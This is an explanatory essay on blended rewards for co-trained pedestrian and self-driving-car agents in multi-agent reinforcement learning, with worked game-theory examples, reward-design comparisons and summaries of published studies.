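# Blended rewards for pedestrians and a self-driving car in multi-agent reinforcement learning

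## A street crossing as a learning problem for two parties

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, so what each learns depends on what the others do. Engineers use it to train self-driving cars in simulation. Some train simulated pedestrians at the same time, so that the car meets people who react to it instead of following a script. The smallest case has one car and one pedestrian heading for the same patch of road. Each is trying to reach a destination, but they will collide if both keep moving and make no progress if both stop.

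The pedestrian and the car each learn from a reward, a number the simulator gives them after every step. The designer writes both rewards and decides how much each party's reward should count for the other. A car that learns only from its own reward will slow down only to the extent that a collision or near miss lowers that reward. The designer can make the pedestrian's delay and injury count for the car too by adding in some of the pedestrian's reward, usually through a weighted sum called a blended reward. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained twelve pedestrians and one car, weighting the two sides equally. A blend like that can make the group better off without helping the pedestrian, who is the one hurt in a collision.

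### The crossing as a game

The first example is a single decision with no learning. The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the car can go or yield. Each chooses without information about the other's choice. The payoffs below are made up, and each cell lists the pedestrian's first and the car's second.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 2, −1 | −100, −20 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 2 |

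Getting through is worth 2 and losing time costs 1. A collision costs the pedestrian 100 and the car 20.

The pedestrian does better by crossing if the car yields (2 against −1) and much better by waiting if the car goes (−1 against −100). The car does better by yielding if the pedestrian crosses (−1 against −20) and by going if the pedestrian waits (2 against −1). Two of the four cells, "cross, yield" and "wait, go", are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither party gains by changing only its own choice. In the other two, the collision and the standoff, either party would have done better by choosing differently.

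This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race at each other and the one who swerves loses. In the textbook version, a driver who swerves does slightly better if the other swerves too. Here, a party that waits gets −1 whatever the other does, but this doesn't change the two stable outcomes. The difficulty is that there are two of them and the parties disagree about which is better. The pedestrian gets 2 in one and −1 in the other, and the car gets the reverse.

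In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) analyse a slightly richer crossing, where a father and daughter stand at the kerb and an autonomous vehicle can keep its speed, slow down or stop. Their game has the same two stable outcomes, plus a third in which both sides randomise. The vehicle gets its highest payoff by keeping its speed while the family waits. The researchers point out that this outcome is fragile, because even a small chance that the family steps out risks a crash, with a penalty of 50 for the vehicle and 100 for the family. If both sides play as safely as they can, the vehicle stops and the family waits, which results in gridlock.

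If a self-driving car always yields, pedestrians learn to push in front of it, and on a busy street it may make no progress at all. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, call this the freezing robot problem. Their alternative, a model called Sequential Chicken, divides the approach into small squares and turns, and on each turn both parties pick slow or fast. In the optimal solution, each party becomes more likely to yield as the gap closes but never certain to, so the car keeps a small, credible threat of not stopping.

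Soni and Fox tested this on 27 people, who each made 20 crossings in front of a real automated vehicle. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts. Pedestrians were more likely to have yielded as the collision point came closer, much as the model predicts. However, the model fit best when a "crash" was as bad as losing three seconds, whereas the car's own controller had assumed 100 and a real collision should count for far more. The setting explains much of this gap, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a passenger could cut the motors at any moment. There were three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger. Soni and Fox also suggest that people were protecting their personal space as much as avoiding being hit. The experiment is decent evidence that people at a crossing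 play something like chicken, but it barely measures how bad they think a collision would be.

Their model also gives both players the same loss in a crash, an assumption that fails on a real street. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), the government's factsheet on pedestrians, notes that pedestrians have no vehicle body to protect them and reports that 1,047 died in collisions with a single car between 2020 and 2024. In the United States, *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports 7,080 pedestrians killed and about 71,635 injured in 2024, with 90% of the deaths in crashes that involved one vehicle. A crash also interrupts the car's trip, damages its bodywork and may lead to the loss of its operator's licence. The table therefore gives the pedestrian −100 and the car −20. The exact ratio is a guess, and Lanzetti and colleagues use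 two to one instead of five to one, but nobody doubts that the pedestrian loses more.

### From one decision to many

A real approach to a crossing lasts several seconds and involves dozens of small decisions. Reinforcement learning deals with such sequences of decisions. An agent, here the car or the pedestrian, observes the situation, takes an action, receives a reward and then faces a new situation. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Researchers also call this network the actor.

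The agent should not grab the best reward available this instant, since stepping off the kerb feels like progress right up to the impact. The goal of training is therefore a high discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and its size matters a lot for safety. Aryan and colleagues chose ten decisions a second and γ = 0.995, so a collision five seconds ahead still counts at 78% of its full weight. With γ = 0.9, it would count at about half a percent, and the agent would learn almost nothing about it until far too late.

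Nobody knows the return in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the current situation. The prediction has the symbol V. Comparing predictions before and after an action gives the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected:

advantage = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 1 for a pedestrian at the kerb. The pedestrian steps out, the car brakes, and the critic's prediction rises to 1.8. With no reward yet and γ close to 1, the advantage is about +0.8, and training makes stepping out more likely in similar situations. Had the car kept its speed, the prediction might have dropped to −30, giving an advantage of about −31 and shifting the policy strongly towards waiting. The reward, including any change the designer makes to it, affects the policy only through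 the advantage.

A problem with two learners is formally a Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markov game by a set of states (situations), a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a discount factor, and a separate reward function for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the combined actions of all the agents. The table above is a Markov game that ends after one step. In most versions, the agents see only part of the state. A car cannot see, among other things, what the pedestrian intends.

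In co-training, the car and the pedestrian learn at the same time. Unlike a lone learner, the car faces an environment that keeps changing, because the pedestrian is part of that environment and is also learning. A habit that worked early in training, such as creeping forward to make people wait, can stop working once the pedestrians have adjusted to it.

Du and colleagues sort multi-agent problems by their rewards. In a cooperative problem, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive one, the rewards always sum to zero. All other problems are mixed-motive, meaning that each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The crossing is mixed-motive because the two parties' payoffs match only in the standoff, and the payoffs in the four cells sum to 1, 1, −2 and −120, never to zero. The collision is the worst outcome for both the car and the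 pedestrian, but their interests conflict over who should go first.

Human drivers face the same mixture with one another. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Oncoming drivers often brake to let the other driver through, which they would never do if they considered only their own reward.

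### One critic in training, separate policies on the road

A simulator has access to the full state of a scene, including things a car could never observe on a street. The standard way to use this extra information is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives the whole scene, while each policy receives only what its own agent could observe. After training, the policies run without the critic.

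MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm of this kind, is the one Aryan and colleagues used. It extends PPO, a single-agent method that mainly works by keeping each policy update small. As Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, PPO divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and ignores any improvement that comes from moving the ratio beyond a fixed margin around 1. Suppose a pedestrian policy waits half the time in some situation, and waiting turns out well. With a margin of 0.2, raising the probability of waiting above 0.6 brings no further gain in that update. MAPPO keeps this rule but uses a central critic. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized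 Execution* (2024) describes a single critic for all agents, with the option of a single policy network as well. Sharing a policy network makes sense for a crowd of similar pedestrians, but much less for a pedestrian and a car, which have different actions.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), which set out MAPPO, restricts the method to agents with a common reward. One critic is enough for such agents because there is only one return to predict. Du and colleagues write that each agent should have its own critic when rewards are private. Later descriptions of MAPPO are looser, and the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) allows the central critic to compute either a shared or an individual value. But a critic with one output predicts one number, and a crossing produces two rewards. The designer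 can train a critic for each party or merge the rewards into one. Merging them requires choosing weights, even if nobody regards that as an ethical choice.

### The weight w and the social value angle

The blend itself is simple. For either party,

blended reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × the other's reward

where w is the share that goes to the other. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 1 it cares only about the other, and at w = 1/2 both parties receive the same number, the average of their two rewards. Take the cell where the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, worth 2 and −1. A selfish car records −1, a car at w = 1/2 records 0.5, and a fully altruistic car records 2. Papers use various symbols for this. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, for instance, put their weight α on the agent's own reward,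 so that w = 1 − α.

Much of the driving literature uses an angle instead. Social value orientation, or SVO, is a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else. Schwarting and colleagues report that roughly half of people come out as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic. They write the measure as an angle φ:

SVO reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

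An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° gives equal weight and 90° is fully altruistic. Crosato and colleagues apply the same formula to a car that meets one pedestrian. Dividing by the sum of the two weights converts the angle to w = sin φ / (cos φ + sin φ), so 30° gives w ≈ 0.37 and 60° gives w ≈ 0.63. Negative angles describe competitive agents, who gain from the other's loss, and fall outside the 0 to 1 range of w.

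The two forms differ in scale. At 45° the SVO weights are both about 0.71 and sum to 1.41, while the weights in the w form always sum to 1. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, but the scale matters if the designer adds a fixed penalty outside the blend, say for speeding, because that penalty is smaller relative to the SVO blend than to the w blend.

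*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses SVO differently, as a target for how rewards should be divided. An agent loses more reward the further the actual division is from its target. At 45°, this penalty favors equal shares, however small, whereas a blended reward favors a large total regardless of who gets it.

At w = 1/2, an outcome that takes 10 from the pedestrian and gives 10 to the car leaves the blended reward unchanged, which is awkward at a crossing. Du and colleagues note that the sum of rewards is only one notion of the collective good, and that a designer could instead judge an outcome by the reward of the worst-off party. Wei and colleagues add a second parameter to their formula to capture fairness. The plain blend has no such parameter, so it can protect the pedestrian only through w and the size of the numbers in the pedestrian's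 own reward.

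## Writing separate rewards and seeing what they produce

The designer has to write one reward for the pedestrians and another for the car before blending them. The designer also needs to train both parties on their own rewards alone, with w = 0 on each side, as a baseline. If pedestrians trained on a blend wait more often, the designer needs that baseline to tell whether the blend caused it or the separate rewards would have produced the same habit.

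### The usual terms

A reward for a road user is a sum of terms, and most designers pick from the same menu:

- Progress. The pedestrian in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) earns 40 for reaching the opposite pavement and up to 5 more along the way. Payments along the way help early in training, when an agent that acts more or less at random rarely arrives.
- Time. A small penalty at every step makes standing still forever a bad plan.
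- Collision. This is a large one-off penalty, sometimes scaled by speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Hitting another vehicle at 50 km/h costs their cars about 2.4 times as much as touching it at a crawl.
- Near misses. The human-like pedestrian loses 3 for coming within three metres of a vehicle without a collision.
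- Traffic rules. Cars commonly pay for speeding or for crossing a red light.
- Comfort. Sisask and colleagues' cars lose up to 0.01 for every tenth of a second in which they brake, accelerate or corner too hard.
- Position. Cars earn a little for staying in lane. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, a system that trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, replace this for pedestrians with a mild penalty for being on the roadway, which leaves room for some jaywalking.
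- Effort. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, charge the pedestrian for the energy it takes to change walking speed.

The ratios between the rewards matter much more than their absolute values. Dividing the collision penalty by the penalty for a second's delay gives the number of seconds of delay that are penalized as much as one collision. The table gives this number for three designs, including the one in *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert, 2021).

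| | Collision | One second of delay | Collision, in seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, each party | −40 | −0.5 | 80 |
| Trumpp and colleagues, each party | −10 | −0.1 | 100 |
| *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, pedestrian | −120 | −0.2 | 600 |

In two of these designs a collision also forfeits an arrival bonus of about 40, which raises the figures to roughly 160 seconds for Wang and colleagues and 800 for the human-like pedestrian. All of these are far too low as estimates of how bad a collision is for a person, since nobody would accept being run over to save a quarter of an hour. They are closer to engineering settings. Trumpp and colleagues picked their values by experiment to keep training stable, and Wang and colleagues settled on 40 because early trials with it gave reasonable crossings. A blended reward passes whatever numbers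 the pedestrian's reward contains on to the car.

Reward terms can also have unintended effects. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car is penalised for touching it. Some cars learned to drive around the end of the line by entering the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in a test simulator. Most of the rest came from a mismatch between the two simulators' rules. The same cars were not penalised for ignoring stop signs, and they mostly stopped at them only when another vehicle was coming.

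### Separate rewards that already overlap

It is tempting to call a car with w = 0 selfish, in the sense of indifferent to the pedestrian. But both parties usually pay for a collision, so their separate rewards already agree on the worst outcome. In Trumpp and colleagues' design each of them loses 10. Blending those two penalties gives, for any weight,

(1 − w) × (−10) + w × (−10) = −10

so the car would be exactly as averse to a collision as before. The blend would change other things. At w = 1/2, the pedestrian's lost seconds would count as much for the car as its own, and the car's penalty for speeding would fall by half, because the pedestrian has no such penalty to average in. With equal collision penalties, in other words, a blend redistributes the cost of waiting and gives the pedestrian no extra protection from injury through the collision term. It can do that only if the pedestrian's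 own collision penalty is the larger one.

In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a vehicle and a pedestrian separate rewards and separate critics. They call this a cooperative game because both aim to avoid a collision. Under Du and colleagues' definitions, it is a mixed-motive game. The disagreement is about labels, but calling the game "cooperative" can suggest that the designer has already taken care of the pedestrian's interests.

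Some designers write concern for the pedestrian into the car's own reward. Chang and colleagues double the car's collision penalty when the other party is a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues give the car a penalty of 30 for driving up to a zebra crossing without yielding to somebody close to the kerb, and 40 for hitting them. Neither design has a weight w, but both give the car incentives to be careful around pedestrians that the car in Trumpp and colleagues' study lacks. Two cars at w = 0 can therefore behave very differently, and the result of comparing a blended car with a "selfish" one depends on which selfish car the researcher chose.

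Not every term describes something the pedestrian wants, either. One term in Pu and colleagues' rewards measures how closely an agent's speed matches the speeds of real people and vehicles in 336 recorded near misses. This is a sensible way to get lifelike movement, but blending the pedestrian's term into the car's reward would reward the car when the pedestrian moves at a realistic speed, which doesn't help the pedestrian.

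### Two independent learners at an unmarked crosswalk

Trumpp and colleagues believed they were the first to train a car and a pedestrian against each other with deep reinforcement learning. The methods are now old, but the set-up is a very clear example of unblended rewards.

One car approaches an unmarked crosswalk at 30 to 50 km/h, one to five seconds away. One pedestrian stands on the left or right side of the street, which is 6 or 7.5 metres wide. Neither has priority. Every tenth of a second, the pedestrian chooses to wait or walk, and the car chooses among six settings from full braking to moderate acceleration. Each loses 0.01 reward per step and 10 in a collision, and the car loses another 0.05 for each step above the speed limit.

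Each agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of every available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate, so there is no separate actor. The two agents learn independently, with no shared critic or exchange of rewards, and each treats the other as part of its surroundings. Training lasted 8,000 episodes, the first 800 of them partly or wholly random. The researchers repeated the training eight times and reported the median.

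What they varied was how well the pedestrian could judge the traffic. Each measurement reaches an agent as

observed value = true value × (1 + n)

where n is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation α. The car's α stayed at 0.05. The pedestrian's ranged from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5, a car 20 metres away will look anywhere from 10 to 30 metres away about two thirds of the time, and it will sometimes look further off than that.

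The median collision rate was zero at α = 0 and 0.1 and peaked at 0.125%, or one crossing in 800, at α = 0.3. It fell at higher values of α, although the pedestrian's view of the road was getting worse. Results varied widely between runs, and at α = 0.4 the upper end of the 80% interval reached 0.304%.

Trumpp and colleagues also trained the car with a pedestrian that followed a fixed rule, walking if the car was at least three seconds away and otherwise waiting. This car's collision rate was also zero at low noise, and it reached 0.135% at α = 0.5, the highest noise level. The car trained with a learning pedestrian did better only at that level, and did the same or worse at lower ones. A third pairing, in which both followed fixed rules, did about as well until the two highest noise levels, where it did worse than either. With eight runs and differences this small, the results hardly favour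 either kind of pedestrian. Each car also met only the kind of pedestrian it had trained with. The researchers expected the car trained with a learning pedestrian to do better on real streets because it had seen a wider range of behaviour, but testing that requires cross-play, in which an agent meets unfamiliar partners.

Collisions fell because the pedestrian became more predictable. At α = 0.4 and above, it tended to step out recklessly and rely on the car to brake. Because it nearly always walked, the car could cope with this more easily than with the hesitant behaviour at lower noise.

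The rewards go a long way towards explaining the habit. Ignoring discounting, stepping out is worthwhile if the expected loss from a collision is smaller than the cost of the time saved:

probability of collision × 10 < 0.1 × seconds saved

A pedestrian who can save three seconds should therefore accept up to a 3% chance of a collision. A careful pedestrian with good eyesight can usually find a gap with less risk than that. One with α = 0.5 can't tell a good gap from a bad one, so waiting takes time and adds little safety. The car sees almost perfectly and loses 10 if it fails to stop. Braking at its hardest setting, it can stop from 50 km/h in about 10 metres, and the shortest starting gap at that speed is about 14 metres. The pedestrian still responded somewhat to danger, and was less reckless from the left pavement, where it had further to walk to reach the car's lane.

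In the simulation, the pedestrian benefits because it goes first and the collision rate drops. But it no longer contributes to its own safety, which now depends on the car seeing it and braking in time. The collision rate doesn't reflect this change. If a real car's sensors missed someone at dusk, or the road was wet, a pedestrian with this habit would have no other protection.

### Crosswalk chicken

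Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, had predicted that people would behave this way. The argument appeared in a journal article, published online in 2016 and in print in 2018, and in a summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016).

The model starts from today's streets, where pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way. They have far more to lose, and there is a small chance that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone and won't stop. A self-driving car removes that chance because it is never drunk, obeys the law and is built to avoid risk. Once pedestrians know this, they can step out and the car will stop. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes the pedestrian in the model as yielding to a human driver but winning against a self-driving car.

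The payoffs from the crossing game in the previous section put a number on this. Let p be the chance that the car keeps going. A pedestrian who waits gets −1 either way. One who crosses gets 2 if the car yields and −100 if it doesn't, so crossing is better when

2(1 − p) − 100p > −1, that is, when p < 3/102, or about 2.9%

With those payoffs, the pedestrian waits if one car in twenty fails to stop, but crosses if only one in a thousand does. Raising the collision penalty from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.03%, so the car has to be much more reliable before the pedestrian will step out. How boldly a simulated pedestrian behaves therefore depends partly on the collision penalty its designer chooses.

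Millard-Ball expected cars to move slowly through dense city centres and trips there to shift to walking and cycling. Planners could respond by adding fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

The argument assumes that cars yield whenever a pedestrian steps out, which is a design decision that manufacturers could change. It also assumes, as Millard-Ball says, that cars have enough distance to brake, so it doesn't cover somebody who walks out from behind a parked van. Finally, people must be able to tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caution that, while automated and human-driven cars share the road, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart may still wait.

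In Trumpp and colleagues' simulation, these conditions hold by construction. The only car is always automated, it learns to stop because of its penalties, and the pedestrian has thousands of episodes to discover this. The researchers connected their result to Millard-Ball's argument. It shows that a learning agent will discover the strategy when the premises are true, which is useful to anyone co-training pedestrians and cars, but it doesn't test whether the premises are true of real streets.

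Evidence from people is more limited. Pedestrians won slightly more than half of the conflicts in Soni and Fox's experiment, but this gives little support to Millard-Ball's argument. To keep the contests close, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further back after each loss, which pushes the share towards one half however people would otherwise behave. The vehicle also didn't always yield, whereas the car in Millard-Ball's argument does. The three emergency stops are better evidence, because the pedestrians who caused them said they would have been less aggressive without the safety passenger. This is the mechanism Millard-Ball describes, with a human in place of the law-abiding software, but the evidence comes from only three people.

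### Other cars and pedestrians trained on separate rewards

In *Modeling interaction policy of autonomous vehicle and pedestrian based on deep reinforcement learning*, published in the journal of Jilin University, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) moved to traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars. They used MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which suits separate rewards because it gives each agent its own critic. During training, each critic takes every agent's actions as input, so the agents don't have to treat each other as part of the environment.

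As Hu and colleagues made the pedestrians' behaviour more random, the automated cars' collision rate first rose and then fell, much as in the earlier study. Delays grew for both automated and human-driven cars. At high levels of randomness, the automated cars avoided collisions better than the human-driven ones.

Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to adaptation by the cars. The cars may be slowing down around erratic pedestrians, or the pedestrians may be stepping out so reliably that the cars can plan for it, as happened with Trumpp and colleagues. Longer delays for cars are consistent with both explanations. The difference matters considerably for pedestrians, because the first explanation means the cars have become more careful, while the second means the pedestrians have become less careful. Collision rates and average delays aren't enough to distinguish the two, so researchers would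 also need to examine when pedestrians step off the kerb and how far away the car is when they do.

Chang and colleagues' system shows how far separate rewards have scaled. Their cars, pedestrians and cyclists start from random behaviour and train without recordings of human traffic or a team objective. The three types share the part of the network that interprets the scene, but each has its own actor and critic. On a benchmark that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles real recordings, the system reached 0.631. A version with the same rewards and physics for all three types scored 0.604, below the 0.619 of Gigaflow, an earlier system that uses scripted pedestrians in this test. Treating the types separately clearly helped, but the comparison changed the rewards, the physics and parts of the network together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rewards alone. The score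 also measures realism, which includes realistic risk-taking, so a high score is not evidence that the pedestrians are safe.

Most work in this field is never compared with real crossings. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, reviewing machine-learning models of how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, name heavy reliance on simulated data as a main weakness. Wang and colleagues, however, trained a pedestrian and a driver together on separate rewards and compared the result with 34 encounters between pedestrians and human drivers at a zebra crossing in Leeds.

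In the simplest version of the model, the pedestrian always went first and the car barely slowed down. The simulated pedestrian had no penalty for walking fast, so it hurried across before the car arrived and avoided any conflict. When the researchers added a penalty for effort and limits on how abruptly either party could change speed, some cars went first and others yielded, as in Leeds. Adding imperfect eyesight brought the simulated paths even closer to the real ones, with an average error of 2.9 metres, compared with 5.2 in the simplest version. Because the researchers added the effort penalty and the speed-change limits together, their comparison can't isolate the effect of effort. Even in the full model, the pedestrian usually crossed first in encounters where the real car had gone ahead of the real pedestrian.

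None of the versions had a blended reward, and the car's reward was the same in all of them. Who went first still changed, because of constraints on how the car and pedestrian could move and one term in the pedestrian's reward. A designer who left those out would start from a baseline in which cars rarely need to yield, and might then credit a blended reward for yielding that a more realistic pedestrian would have caused anyway.

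## Choosing the weights: what equal shares do at a crossing

Once both rewards are defined, the designer has to choose the weight w. Setting w = 1/2 seems neutral because it gives both parties equal weight. The one-step crossing game is small enough to solve by hand, so it is useful for checking the effect of equal weights.

### The same game at two weights

At w = 1/2, both parties receive the average of the two original payoffs in each cell.

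| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0.5 (from 2 and −1) | −60 (from −100 and −20) |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1 (from −1 and −1) | 0.5 (from −1 and 2) |

Equal shares remove the conflict between the pedestrian and the car. "Cross, yield" and "wait, go" are both still equilibria, but each now gives both parties a reward of 0.5, so neither has a reason to prefer either one. They still have to end up in one of those two cells, and they choose without information about each other.

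For parties with no way to coordinate, game theory offers a mixed equilibrium. Both choose at random, and each moves just often enough that the other does equally well with either action. Let p be the chance that the pedestrian crosses and q the chance that the car goes. At w = 0, the pedestrian is indifferent at the threshold worked out earlier for stepping out, q = 3/102 ≈ 2.9%. The car is indifferent when

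2(1 − p) − 20p = −1, so p = 3/22 ≈ 13.6%

At w = 1/2 the two parties have the same payoffs, so one equation serves for both:

0.5(1 − q) − 60q = −(1 − q) + 0.5q, so p = q = 1.5/62 ≈ 2.4%

A collision happens when both move, which has probability p × q.

| | w = 0 | w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 13.6% | 2.4% |
| Car goes | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Collision | 0.40% | 0.06% |
| Standoff | 83.8% | 95.2% |
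| Pedestrian's own average payoff | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Car's own average payoff | −1.00 | −0.94 |

Collisions drop from about one in 250 encounters to one in 1,700. Nearly all of the drop comes from the pedestrian crossing less than a fifth as often, while the car goes almost as often as before.

This happens because each party's rate depends on the other's payoffs. A selfish car loses only 20 in a crash, so the pedestrian has to step out fairly often before the risk cancels out the car's gain from going. An equal-shares car loses 60 and gains half as much by going first, so a much smaller risk cancels out its gain. Equal shares also cut the pedestrian's gain from getting across from 3 to 1.5 and the extra loss in a collision from 99 to 60.5, but these two changes have roughly opposite effects on the car's rate.

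The group is better off, and the car gets about four fifths of the improvement. The pedestrian is hit less often but also gets across less often, and these two effects almost cancel in the pedestrian's own payoff. With a larger collision penalty, the two effects would still nearly cancel, because the car would go correspondingly less often.

These numbers describe strangers who meet once and can't coordinate, and they are a poor forecast of where training ends up. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) leaves mixed equilibria out of its analysis because learning pushes agents away from them. Its games differ from the crossing, but the same thing happens here. If the car goes even slightly less than 2.9% of the time, a selfish pedestrian does best by always crossing, and the car then does best by always yielding.

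### Nothing decides who yields

Following two learners that respond to each other's past behaviour gives a rough prediction of which of the two stable outcomes training will reach. Suppose each starts out expecting the other to move half the time. Both hold back, and as each sees the other holding back, their estimates fall at the same pace. At w = 0, the car starts going once its estimate of p drops below 13.6%, while the pedestrian would start crossing only once its estimate of q dropped below 2.9%. The car's threshold is higher because it has less to lose, so it starts going first, and from then on the pedestrian learns to wait.

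At w = 1/2 both thresholds are 2.4%. If the two learners stayed exactly in step, they would both set off at the same moment and collide. In a real training run, random differences in the starting networks or the early episodes would break the tie. Some runs would then produce pedestrians who walk and a car that waits, and others would produce pedestrians who wait and a car that drives. Both kinds of run score 0.5 on the blended reward, so a designer who monitors only that reward would not notice that the pedestrian's own payoff is 2 in the first and −1 in the second.

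No other weight shared by both agents removes the ambiguity about who goes first. Unless the agents are completely altruistic (w = 1), the car does better by going when the pedestrian waits, because stopping would help nobody. Likewise, the pedestrian does better by crossing when the car yields. Both equilibria therefore remain for every w below 1. When w is above 1/2, the two disagree again, but now each prefers that the other go first.

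People seem to settle who goes first by convention. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,456 short crossing games played by 96 participants. One player controlled a pedestrian's speed and the other a vehicle's. Each started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed, and gained 50 for getting through first. A collision wiped out both scores and cost the vehicle's player 100 points and the pedestrian's player 150. A head start or a higher starting speed affected who passed first, but when neither side had such an advantage, the vehicle was still more likely to pass first.

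That matches the rough argument for w = 0, where the agent with the lighter collision penalty goes first. But the evidence comes from a computer game played for points, and the researchers paid participants by their final ranking, which rewards beating other people as well as coordinating with them. So it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

Yang and colleagues also built small driving and walking policies by imitating a language model's decisions, and let each policy play against a copy of itself. Policies whose instructions left out relative advantage scored lower. Two identical copies can only settle which should go and which should yield if their situations differ. An equal blend removes one such difference by giving both agents the same penalty for a crash. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, remove the same difference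 in their model by treating a car that meets a pedestrian as equivalent to two vehicles at an unsigned intersection.

The researchers also calculated a social value angle for each player from both players' movements. In the smoothest games, the two angles soon summed to about 90°, with one player claiming priority and the other giving way. The sum stayed below 90° in games that ended in a collision. These angles describe behaviour and aren't training weights, but they suggest that a good crossing depends more on complementary roles than on equal concern. The human convention offers the pedestrian little comfort, since it resolves the standoff by having the pedestrian give way because they are easier to hurt.

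### Making only one party prosocial

The designer could give the two parties different weights. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied the extreme case, in which one agent counts its partner's reward and the partner stays selfish. Their formula is the standard blend, with α in place of w.

They worked on the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each can instead forage alone for a smaller, safe reward. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets hurt. Hunting together and foraging separately are both equilibria, and both players prefer hunting together. But even moderate doubt that the partner will hunt makes foraging the sensible choice, so selfish learners often get stuck foraging.

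In their basic version, a joint hunt pays 2 and foraging pays 1. Take −2 as the payoff for hunting alone. A selfish agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 75%:

2p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 1, so p ≥ 3/4

At w = 1/2, an agent that forages while its partner hunts also counts the partner's injury, and an agent that hunts alone counts the partner's safe meal. Both cases are now worth −0.5, and the threshold falls to 37.5%:

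2p − 0.5(1 − p) ≥ −0.5p + (1 − p), so p ≥ 3/8

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's weight enlarges the set of starting points from which learning reaches the joint hunt. If one player's weight is high enough, learning reaches the joint hunt from every starting point except the unstable mixed one. In simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two.

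In the same calculation for the crossing, if the pedestrian stays selfish and only the car is trained at w = 1/2, the pedestrian's threshold stays at 2.9% and the car's falls from 13.6% to 2.4%. Two learners that start undecided and adjust at the same pace now reach the pedestrian's threshold first, so the pedestrian crosses and the car yields. The margin is thin at w = 1/2 but widens at w = 0.75, where the car's threshold is 0.9%. An unequal pair of weights can therefore settle the order in the pedestrian's favour, which the equal pair can't do.

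The proof doesn't carry over to the crossing, however, because it relies on both players ranking the equilibria the same way, so that one agent's generosity leads the other towards an outcome they both prefer. At the crossing, the car gives up 3 so that the pedestrian can gain 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that outside the Stag Hunt a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, and Millard-Ball's assertive pedestrians would be an example. Peysakhovich and Lerer also note that when an agent has little influence over other agents' rewards, including them adds noise to its learning signal and can slow learning.

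Their results with five players were mixed. When every player interacted with every other, a single prosocial agent made little difference. In a star-shaped network, making the central player prosocial greatly improved the odds of a good outcome. A crossing with one car and a dozen pedestrians who mostly interact with the car resembles the star, which is mildly encouraging. In another five-player game, where the lowest effort by any player determined the result, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

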